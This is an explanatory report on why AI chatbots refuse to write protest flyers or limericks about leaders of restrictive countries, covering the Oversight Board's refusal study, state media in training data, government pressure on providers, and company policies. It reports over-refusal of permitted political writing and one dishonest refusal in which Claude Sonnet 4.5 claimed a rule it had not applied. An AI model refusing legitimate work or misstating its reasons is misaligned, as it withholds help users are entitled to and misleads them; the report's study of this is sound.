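On average, the models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones. The Board also counted a flyer or limerick that contained no criticism as a refusal, so these figures include some deflection. In its statistical analysis, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries as for permissive ones. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

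The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.1 refused many of these requests about almost every country, including 82.5% of those about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive countries. The tenth model was GPT-5 mini.

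Most of the models that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding on collective-action potential, since people use flyers to bring others to a protest.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the King of Thailand or Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia. It refused four of the five about President Erdoğan of Turkey. In one of those refusals it wrote that its restriction "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", which was untrue, since it had written the flyers against Trump.

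Gemini 3 Pro refused all five flyers about the King of Cambodia and four of the five about the King of Thailand. Its reasoning on these two monarchs nearly always mentioned criminal penalties and lèse-majesté. This does not establish that the law caused the refusals, because a model generates an explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, and the explanation may have little to do with what produced the refusal. The Board treats such statements only as clues about a model's training.

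The study has other limits. Its main finding rests on two prompts, and the results for each leader's flyer rest on five answers to the same question. The ten countries differ in many ways besides their speech laws. The Board reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services and switched off the optional safety filters, so an ordinary app may behave differently. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* attributes the high refusal rate of Gemini's consumer interface to its safety filters.

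Newer models may also give different results. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts based on factual statements. Some of the statements were critical of China, such as one about the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and others were harmless. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests critical of China and 70% of the harmless ones. This makes it risky to assume that Anthropic's newer models would refuse to write the flyer about Xi, though it does not prove that they would write it, because sharing a fact is a different task from attacking a leader.

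### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reported phrases from Chinese state media in Claude and GPT. It contains six linked studies of how such text gets into models and changes their answers.

The researchers looked for overlapping passages between two collections of Chinese "state-coordinated" media and the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training language models. One collection contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other contained 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

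For documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked those sites would still keep most of the state's text, because other websites had copied it.

Waight and colleagues tested how state-controlled news affects a model. They took Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, or general web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a weaker effect.

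The researchers also asked each version, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model said that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country, while the version trained on the same amount of web text still called it autocratic. The comparison between the two kinds of news suggests that the scripts themselves had an effect beyond that of more Chinese news. But the researchers acknowledge in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that a model is more easily influenced by what it learned last. The experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but gives little idea of how far they have shifted any commercial model.

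Outsiders cannot retrain GPT or Claude, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers in two languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. On other subjects, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. In a larger comparison with an AI judge, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus.

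The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. They included Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Thailand and Turkey. Where the media were less free, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if models learn from controlled media. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the audit with current models in 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

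The researchers found no evidence that any government had tried to influence foreign models. But a state that floods its own internet with official articles for domestic readers may influence those models by accident.

This mechanism explains the Board's results only in part. The Board wrote its prompts in English, while the extra training on scripted news had its strongest effect in Chinese. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were, whereas the Board's main finding concerns refusals. Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a flyer against Xi, but its clear answers on whether to support a restrictive government were all no, nearly always with reasoning about human rights. A model that had only absorbed official praise would be unlikely to respond this way. DeepSeek V3.2 fits that description better, since all 60 of its clear answers to opinion questions about China sided with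 the Chinese authorities.

English text could lead to refusals in another way. A model trained on many news reports about Thais imprisoned for insulting the king may learn to associate criticism of him with crime and danger, even though the journalists who wrote the reports opposed the law. This is a guess, but it would explain how a model can refuse to criticise a government that it also advises people not to support.

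### Evidence that would separate the causes

The Board could not determine why the models refused. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who led the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects. Even if the companies were careless, that would not explain how the restrictions got into the models. The table lists four possible causes, which may operate together.

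| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Text absorbed in pre-training | Answers change with the language of the prompt | Train two copies of a model, one without the state media |
| Caution about risk to the user | Fewer refusals when the user is clearly somewhere safe | Vary the location that the user gives |
| Company terms on obeying local law | Refusals depend on the law where the user lives | Vary the user's country, and examine the company's training instructions |
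| Restrictions in downloadable weights | Refusals continue when another company runs the model | Run the same weights on several services without filters |

Developers have begun to act on the first cause. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, partly by using a list of websites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They also filtered some Russian-language material by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as gay rights and leaves mainly the official view online. Comparing the model with one trained on the unfiltered data would show how much difference the filtering made.

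Such filtering requires the developer to decide which Russian writing is propaganda, and it may remove independent authors' work along with it. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine learning specialist at Esade Business School, suggests a milder approach in Tang's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026). Developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of the same official story as thousands of independent sources.

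Researchers can also compare a pre-trained model with the finished assistant. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen, in which researchers trained the pre-trained model to imitate the assistant's internal activity on harmless text, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. The two Qwen models differed sharply on prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, whereas a similar pair of Llama 2 models did not. This suggests that the later training introduced the sensitivity, although it cannot show that anyone intended it. For closed models, only the provider can make this comparison.

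Company terms alone are a weak explanation for the refusals. All six providers in the Board's study tell users to obey local law, yet xAI's Grok 4 Fast and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no flyers or limericks. Someone in Australia who writes a flyer about the Thai king breaks no Australian law, so a sensible reading of these terms would not require a refusal. A company might still have trained a model on a cruder rule, such as avoiding anything illegal in the country under discussion.

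Even that cruder rule fits the results poorly. Turkey enforces laws against criticising the authorities, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer about Erdoğan. Requests about Taiwan, which enforces no such laws, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten countries, above one of the restrictive ones. The Claude models contributed most to that rate, and may have treated Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China, which is unrelated to Taiwanese speech law.

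The evidence for restrictions in downloadable weights is better. The Board ran both DeepSeek models on Google's cloud, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the refusals. Even with Google's optional filters off, the models refused about a third of the requests about restrictive countries. The most likely source is the weights. Qiu and colleagues warn that companies building on these weights may pass on the restrictions without their users knowing.

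Kimi K3 has restrictions both in the model itself and in a filter run by Moonshot. In the experiment by Quelle and colleagues, it complied with 88% of the harmless requests but only 24% of the 200 critical of China. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of those 200 before the model could answer. Even if the model would have complied with all 55, its rate would have risen only to about 52%, so most of the gap would remain for a foreign company that runs its own copy without the filter.

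A model's Chinese origin alone does not predict this behaviour. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, complied with 92% of the requests critical of China, compared with 99% of the harmless ones. A company choosing a Chinese model would learn more from testing it than from knowing where its developer is based.

### Does declining protect the user?

A provider could defend these refusals as protecting people. Criticising the king in Thailand can lead to prison, and a chatbot that produces a flyer without mentioning this risk may harm its user. The same caution may explain the American models' refusals about China in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

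The wording of the Board's flyer prompt strengthens this defence. The prompt began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok or Riyadh. The tester was in Australia, but the prompt did not say so, and a model reached through a cloud service normally receives only the text. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia, but none of its prompts described such a protest.

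The opinion questions also provide some support. When the models answered that there were no good reasons to protest, 133 of 232 rationales (57%) mentioned "risk" if the government was restrictive, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) if it was permissive. These rationales are no more reliable as explanations than Gemini's remarks about lèse-majesté, but they suggest that the models associate protest in countries with restrictive governments with danger. They are also poor answers to the question, because the chance of arrest is a reason to stay at home but does not mean that the protesters lack good reasons.

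The results for Taiwan count against the defence that models refuse because of the danger to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four times out of five to write a flyer criticising President Lai Ching-te, which would put nobody in Taipei at risk of prison. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake and wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, although Turkey punishes some criticism of its leaders.

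Even when the danger is real, refusing to help is a poor way to reduce it. The main risk comes from distributing a flyer, and a determined protester can write one without a chatbot. A warning would give her information she might lack, such as the penalty for insulting the king, and leave the decision to her. The rule that a restriction must be the least intrusive one binds states, but its reasoning applies well here because a model can warn and help in the same reply.

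The refusal is hardest to defend when the user is in Australia. Most people who write such a flyer in Brisbane are in no danger from it, so refusing withholds help and protects nobody. Some users, such as a Thai student who plans to go home or a Uyghur exile with relatives in Xinjiang, may have good reason to keep their names off a flyer. But they can probably assess the danger better than the model can, and for them, too, a warning is more useful than a refusal.

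A better experiment would ask for the same flyer for a protest in Bangkok and for one outside the Thai embassy in Canberra. If a model refused only the first, concern for the user's safety would be a plausible cause. If it refused both, its provider could no longer cite user safety as a defence, at least for users in Canberra. The experiment could also give the model the option of writing the flyer and adding a warning. A provider whose main concern was safety should want its model to choose that option in Bangkok.

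The three requests about a separatist movement raise the same issues when the user lives abroad, for example as a member of the movement's diaspora in Melbourne. The explanation she gets may depend on the language she uses, since models are more likely to favour the government when asked in the language of a country with a controlled press. Her success with the petition would depend on the model, because the cautious ones tend to withhold help with organising. Models would usually refuse to write the call for an armed attack, whichever country it concerned. The Board's models refused 94% of the requests for violent content about permissive countries and 92% of those about restrictive ones.

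She would also have trouble challenging a refusal in court, because Australia has restricted neither the explanation nor the petition. The other country's government may never have contacted the provider, and if the model learned its caution from newspapers, there is no order for a judge to review. In practice, only the provider can find out why the model refused and change how it responds.

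## How companies respond when governments ask for different answers

When a government demands different answers from a model, the provider has to decide whether to change them, which users the change will affect, and what to tell those users. Outside China and India, the clearest examples are court orders in Turkey, public complaints by officials in Russia, and the United Arab Emirates' reported negotiations for its own model.

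### Turkey's orders against Grok

Anyone on the social network X can mention Grok's account in a post and get a public reply. On 9 July 2025, Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked some of these replies. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, put the number at about 50, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities accused Grok of insulting President Erdoğan, religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey.

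The blocking request relied on Turkey's internet law and cited a threat to public order, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reported. That law lets the authorities block a single post for insulting Atatürk or for any threat to public security, according to *Discipline and punish*, a study by the Warsaw research centre OSW. Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation. The insult offences carry a maximum sentence of four years, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*, although prosecutors would need to find a person to charge.

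What Grok wrote is less certain. A pro-government television channel reported that it had replied to users' prompts with vulgar remarks about Erdoğan and his late mother. Grok's antisemitic posts caused an outcry at about the same time, so the insults may also have resulted from the instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

A second order, in September, covered Grok's whole X account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* gives its legal basis as Article 8/A of the internet law, which protects national security and public order. A Turkish free speech association made the order public, and nobody had disclosed which court issued it. X had not yet applied the order when the news broke. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account* adds that, according to a post from Grok's account, word of the ruling came from the association's monitoring project.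 A chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what X's lawyers knew, and it is not a proper notice to users.

Both orders targeted published posts rather than the model itself. Blocking 50 replies does not stop Grok from writing similar ones the next day, which may explain why the authorities then targeted the account. But an account ban also affects people who ask Grok about unrelated subjects, such as football. The Strasbourg court objected to similar overreach when Turkey blocked all of YouTube over ten pages. There is no sign that xAI responded by making the model more cautious everywhere. In a March 2026 test, Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick about Turkey's authorities that the Oversight Board requested.

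### Russian officials who wanted an answer

In May 2024, Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's presidential Human Rights Council, complained that two Russian voice assistants, Yandex's Alice and VKontakte's Marusia, were avoiding questions about the war in Ukraine (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*, 2024). Neither would discuss the status of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions or the massacre of civilians in Bucha.

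Fadeyev had expected propaganda from ChatGPT but found that it gave one side's opinion and then the other's. He wanted Russian assistants to answer too, and called the matter "a fundamental ideological question", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). Another participant, Igor Ashmanov, argued that a child should get only one answer. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Yandex's model "a terrible coward" and threatened to have the company designated a "foreign agent", according to the Lithuanian outlet Respublica.

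This pressure was informal, but the written law gave companies a reason to stay silent. Since March 2022, Russia has punished "false information" about its army with up to 15 years in prison, so saying nothing about Bucha was probably safest for Yandex, even though it could not satisfy Fadeyev.

Tests of Russian models published in 2025 mostly found refusals. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* reports that YandexGPT and GigaChat, which is made by the state bank Sberbank, refused questions about politicians most often when the user wrote in Russian. They also refused more often when the politician was Russian-born, and some of their refusals were canned texts. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) reports that Sberbank's image generator, Kandinsky, blocked 49% of prompts about the war in Ukraine, while the American generator Midjourney blocked none. Kandinsky even blocked some prompts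 about "liberation" by Russian forces, the Kremlin's own term, so its filter evidently depended mainly on a prompt's subject and little on its viewpoint.

A more recent test of Alice had a different result. In January 2026 a research project called Policy Genome published a study of how six chatbots answered seven questions about Russian claims, such as the allegation that the Bucha massacre was staged (Euronews, 2026). In the Kyiv Independent, the study's author reports that Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English, which is six out of seven in each language.

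Alice's Russian answers are roughly what Fadeyev had asked for, but the study cannot show that his complaint caused them. The 2025 test of YandexGPT and GigaChat was about politicians, so it does not show how Yandex's model previously answered questions about the war. Seven questions is also a small sample. Russian training data could explain some of the official claims, but not why the same assistant refused in English. Russians who dislike the official claims or the refusals can try other chatbots, and Meduza's *Certain topics are temporarily restricted* (2025) notes that they reportedly prefer foreign ones.

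### A ChatGPT for the Emirates

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 6 February that OpenAI was working with G42 on a model tuned for the UAE. G42 is an AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, owns shares in OpenAI.

OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the Emirati government's own use. The more controversial details come from unnamed sources, who expected the model to accommodate the country's political outlook and speech restrictions as well as its dialect. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The parties were still working out the details, so nobody outside could test whether the model would do this.

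Albergotti mentions no law that requires OpenAI to build such a version, and the UAE appears to be asking as a customer. Emirati law still affects the ordinary ChatGPT, which will remain available in the country. OpenAI plans to adapt ChatGPT's answers where the law prohibits certain content and to tell users when it does. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message that the request violates local law. Many people could see such messages, since OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a plan to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

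### What the companies' own rules promise

OpenAI published its policy on adapting models to different countries, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), on the day Albergotti's article appeared. OpenAI promises that localization may affect a model's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". It also promises that if ChatGPT omits something for legal reasons, each affected response will indicate what type of information is missing and why, and that OpenAI will mark anything it adds.

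OpenAI makes its promise about facts for products that it offers directly to consumers. A chatbot that presented the monarchy's position would break that promise if it were such a product. Only a shorter list of "red lines" covers every deployment, including those for governments. It rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and "eroding participation in civic processes". A version for Emirati civil servants could perhaps favour the government's account without crossing these red lines, depending on what OpenAI counts as manipulation.

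The policy builds on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company's models should behave and ranks the instructions they may receive. Root rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, and users' requests. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. Governments have no rank of their own. A government can influence the model by compelling or persuading OpenAI, which writes the top two levels, or by becoming a customer whose instructions count as a developer's.

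In the October 2025 edition, localization may not override any principle above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This exception is large because it applies whether or not the law in question respects human rights. Another difficulty is that the rule "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, so localization can override it. The default of presenting an objective point of view ranks higher, so localization alone cannot remove it.

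OpenAI illustrates this guideline with a question about Tiananmen Square. It rejects both a refusal that changes the subject and a reply that describes the square's monuments and celebrations but leaves out the 1989 protests. A higher-ranking rule against misleading users by omission should also rule out the second reply. The rules against an open refusal are weaker, so a country could more easily get ChatGPT to avoid a subject than to give a distorted answer.

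OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It last updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, and the summary of the update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers topics such as teenagers and false premises but does not mention local law. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also commits the company never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. This commitment concerns hidden instructions, whereas Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts models to local markets through additional training.

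Under the Spec, a ChatGPT user who asks for the separatist movement's case should get a fair account of it. The model should refuse to write the call for an armed attack, because root rules forbid help with violence. It is less clear whether the model should write the petition, because the Spec allows persuasive political writing for a broad audience but also notes that OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "political campaigning or lobbying". That ban might apply to an organiser who wanted a complete referendum campaign, even if no government had objected.

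In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to treat contested political questions even-handedly. Businesses that build on Claude may restrict what it does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. If a restriction came from a government, users would know that Claude had refused but might not know that the government was involved.

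Google, Meta and xAI tell users in their terms to obey local law, but those clauses do not settle what the company will do if a ministry asks for a different answer. The Oversight Board considers it unclear what principles generative AI companies apply when national law conflicts with human rights standards.

### When local law conflicts with human rights

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address this conflict, although they are not legally binding on companies. Under the principles, a company should obey the law where it operates and also respect human rights. Under Principle 23, a company that cannot fully do both should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". On a fair reading, a company may comply with a bad law if it has no realistic alternative, but it should not restrict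 more than the law requires.

Under Principle 19, a company's responsibility also covers harm linked to it through a business relationship. The Oversight Board concludes that developers should help their business customers understand when government pressure has influenced a model's responses. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would remain partly responsible for a slanted answer from an Emirati version of ChatGPT even if a partner ran the service.

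The Global Network Initiative gives its member companies more practical rules. When a government intervenes in an AI service, the company should document the demand and assess its legality, legitimacy and necessity. It should then interpret the demand narrowly and challenge it if it is disproportionate. Companies should also decide in advance how to respond when officials put nothing in writing or ignore their own country's procedures. They should notify users of restrictions where the law allows.

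Suppose a regulator orders a provider to stop its chatbot from producing "content that threatens territorial integrity". A company that follows these rules would ask for the order in writing and for its legal basis. It could then interpret the phrase as covering only the call for an armed attack, which its model should refuse anyway, and continue to help with the explanation and the petition. If the regulator answered that the order included the petition, the company would have to go to court, comply or leave.

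Narrow interpretation is also harder to apply to a model than to a social network. A platform can remove one post without affecting others, but a model trained not to help with one kind of petition may become reluctant to help with other kinds. A company can more easily limit a filter to the wording of an order, and can switch it off if a court overturns the order.

### What each response costs

| Response | Cost to users | Cost to the company |
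|---|---|---|
| Leave the market | People in the country lose the whole service and may turn to domestic models with official answers | Lost revenue |
| Restrict only inside the country | Local users lose some answers | Separate controls for each country, and a way to tell where users are |
| Restrict everywhere | Users abroad also lose answers that their own law allows | Little extra engineering, but criticism in other countries |
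| Comply and disclose | Users lose the answer but know that they should look elsewhere | Bad press, an annoyed government, and legal risk if the order is secret |
| Comply silently | Users may mistake a partial answer for a complete one | Very little, unless somebody finds out |

A company can limit a restriction to one country and also tell users about it. In most cases, the least harmful way to comply with an unjust but binding order is to do both and to restrict as little as possible. The Oversight Board points out that social media companies already block some content in one country while leaving it up elsewhere. An AI provider can do the same fairly easily with filters and system prompts. If it trains the restriction into a model's weights, it must either maintain a separate version for that country or impose the restriction on everyone.

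A provider can more easily justify leaving a country when the government insists on false answers. A notice lets users know that something is missing, but it would not make a false account of Bucha true. The provider could offer to have the model openly refuse such questions, and leave if the government won't accept that. But leaving also harms people who use the chatbot for schoolwork or medical questions and never ask about politics.

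Silent compliance may cost companies the least money. Albergotti expects plenty of business from people who want AI to make them more productive and don't ask it sensitive political questions. Such customers would rarely notice a political restriction or cancel a subscription because of one. He does see bad press as an immediate risk for companies that censor, but that risk depends on someone discovering the restriction. He also notes that people in countries with strict censorship may switch to open models that run on their own devices.

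### Sixteen requests for information

In 2026 the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or a model's responses, to make a model produce or withhold specific information, or to make it promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal basis, data and examples. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, describes the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box*.

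None of the agencies supplied the information.

| Country | Agency | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Six bodies, including the Supreme Federal Court and the Federal Police | No information or no relevant policy |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | No information or no relevant policy |
| India | Three ministries, including the IT ministry | No information or no relevant policy |
| India | Election Commission | Refused, citing commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and upheld the refusal on appeal |
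| South Africa | Communications department | No formal response |
| United Kingdom | Home Office and the media regulator Ofcom | No information or no relevant policy |
| United Kingdom | Science and technology department | Too costly to answer, then no reply to a narrower request |
| United Kingdom | Metropolitan Police | No relevant policy; would not confirm or deny holding the rest, citing national security among other grounds |

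Many of the agencies may never have contacted an AI company about a model's answers, so these responses are not evidence of a hidden campaign to control chatbots. The Indian IT ministry's response is harder to accept, because in 2024, after the dispute over Gemini, it publicly told platforms how to handle unreliable AI models. Perhaps its officials did not think an advisory counted as a request. The Election Commission cited the exemption for trade secrets, which could mean that it holds relevant documents, but an agency can also cite an exemption out of caution.

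The Board chose the five countries partly because social media companies report many government requests from them, and partly because their information laws work reasonably quickly. The exercise therefore did not cover Turkey or the UAE. Freedom of information requests also cannot uncover telephone calls that nobody wrote down.

### What transparency reports leave out

Company reports do not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no figure for government demands to change or restrict what a model says. For the first half of 2026, it lists 620 "non-content", 146 "content" and 28 emergency requests from governments, all for data about users. A "content" request seeks things such as users' prompts and the replies. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic also publishes the number of government requests for prompts and responses, how many it complied with and how many accounts they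 affected.

*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes how police can ask a provider to identify whoever entered a particular prompt. In its example, an American child safety case, the request was narrow and helped to solve the crime. In a country that punishes separatism, the same technique could lead police to a woman who asked for help with a petition, which would be far worse for her than a refusal. But figures on data requests do not show whether a government changed the answer she got.

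OpenAI could probably also count demands about content. Its *Report Content* page refers to processes for restricting content "based on local laws", and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page directs governments that want content removed to an online portal. Asare-Kyei reports that, under the company's policy on such requests, OpenAI considers human rights impacts and may inform users unless the law forbids it. "May" is weaker than the February promise of a notice in each affected response, although the two policies cover somewhat different situations. OpenAI sets a firmer condition for handing over user data. Except in emergencies, its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires valid legal process that is consistent with international human rights norms.

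The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, from training to daily operation. It also wants them to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law, and to tell businesses that build on their models about any restrictions. The Board says users should get a notice that identifies the country and the restriction, even if the pressure was informal. Some of these measures have precedents. Google, Meta and X already publish information about government requests to remove posts. In 2024, following a recommendation from the Board, Meta began telling users when it had removed a post because of a government request.

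Notices about informal pressure would be the hardest to get. A company that gives in to a phone call to avoid trouble will not want to announce it, and in some countries secrecy rules would prevent it. Publishing totals for each country every six months would be less risky for a company than putting a notice beside every answer, but it would not help a user reading an incomplete answer today.

A notice also has to come from a reliable source, and a model's own explanation, such as Gemini's remark about lèse-majesté, is not reliable. The software that applies a restriction should therefore generate the notice from a record of the order behind the restriction. No such record exists for caution that a model learned from its training data.

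## Can a model that obeys the state be called aligned?

A provider may succeed completely in making its chatbot follow a state security clause. The chatbot then declines whatever the clause forbids and helps with everything else, and an engineer could fairly report that it has met its alignment target. Many people would still hesitate to call it aligned, because "aligned" suggests that a model's behaviour is good as well as predictable.

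The argument for using the word runs as follows:

- To align a model is to make it follow values set by those entitled to set them.
- A state is entitled to set limits on what models say within its territory.
- A state security clause is such a limit.
- So a model that follows the clause is aligned.

Most of the dispute concerns the state's entitlement, which has defenders well outside the governments that write such clauses.

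### The case for sovereignty in AI

The official case is diplomatic rather than philosophical. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in another country's "social systems and social order", and says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) adds support for countries, especially in the Global South, that want AI suited to their "national conditions", and calls for preserving the diversity of human civilisation.

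A government can easily use these two documents to defend its security clause, though neither discusses what a chatbot may say about separatism. Any general chatbot reflects somebody's judgement about how to discuss a country's unity. If the state does not make that judgement, a foreign company will, and it answers to its shareholders and its own government. The state also has to deal with any violence that results, and its officials can claim to know better than an engineer in San Francisco what a pamphlet might lead to.

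Writers who are not defending a security clause also worry about foreign companies. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Chatbots as Digital Diplomats* (2026) objects to domestic political influence by corporations "answerable to no one in your country", and compares it with the foreign propaganda that once needed radio and printing presses. Colonial powers changed the moral beliefs of the people they ruled, and Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) argues that a model provider does the same when it treats Western ethics as universally correct. Users of a closed model have to live with its provider's view of right and wrong.

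However, Varshney's remedy does not help governments much. He wants open models that communities can adapt to their own values, and gives the example of UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made for East Africa by further training Meta's Llama 2 on Kiswahili text. He draws on the Hindu idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, notions of right and wrong that depend on context. A Kurdish or Uyghur community could use the same reasoning against a national government that imposes one official morality.

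In Sinification's *Sinicising AI*, the Chinese scholar Zheng Yongnian argues that DeepSeek produces knowledge in the same way as ChatGPT, and that China will slide into Western ways of thinking unless its social scientists develop their own "knowledge systems". *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gives him some support. It gave models two widely used surveys of moral values and found that Chinese models tended to reinforce American values, despite the official directive on socialist values. A model can evidently avoid forbidden subjects without sharing the state's outlook on other subjects.

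Taiwan has used the sovereignty argument against China. According to Lawfare, it began a $7.4 million project in 2023 to build its own model, TAIDE, from Llama and Taiwanese government and media data, partly to counter the influence of Chinese chatbots. Building a national model adds to users' choices without removing any. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides sovereignty into control of data, computing, models and norms, and treats it as a matter of degree. A country can therefore gain a good deal of independence without dictating any model's answers. It may not even have to break with foreign companies, which now sell "sovereignty-as-a-service", according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026).

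### Two meanings of "aligned"

In a purely technical sense, a model is aligned if it reliably follows its target, whoever chose it. Ball and Hackemann call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic" for this reason. The training that stops a model from giving out bomb instructions can also stop it from discussing a historical event, and the method doesn't guarantee a good result. In this sense, a model that obeys a security clause is aligned, but so is one that a fraudster has trained to write convincing scams. A government therefore gains little from having its model called aligned in this sense.

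The argument avoids this difficulty by requiring that those who set the values be entitled to do so. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that AI systems people use to exercise power over others should follow standards that are "not just fair, but *legitimate*".

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, separates alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, from legitimacy, which concerns who has the right to set those objectives and whether the people affected accept it. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a political revolt. On this usage, someone could call the obedient chatbot aligned and still deny that anybody had the right to make it obey. Whether or not the two concepts are separated, the state has to show that it has the right to set the chatbot's objectives.

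### Does governing a territory confer the right?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel concedes a surprising amount to the state. People hold different but reasonable beliefs about morality, so he thinks designers should look for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to program the one true moral theory. He finds it appealing to align a system with the principles of justice held in the society where it operates, provided those principles have the right kind of support. Non-liberal societies can have such principles too.

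But Gabriel denies that "whoever happens to govern a territory" gains the right to decide how AI is used there. He argues that some practices are oppressive even when most people support them, and that designers may need to build in limits against them. He adds that societies with decent but different principles also come into conflict, and that advanced AI may be a global technology that nobody can easily divide by country. This last reason has weakened the most, since providers can now give each country its own filters and system prompts, although restrictions built into downloadable weights still cross borders.

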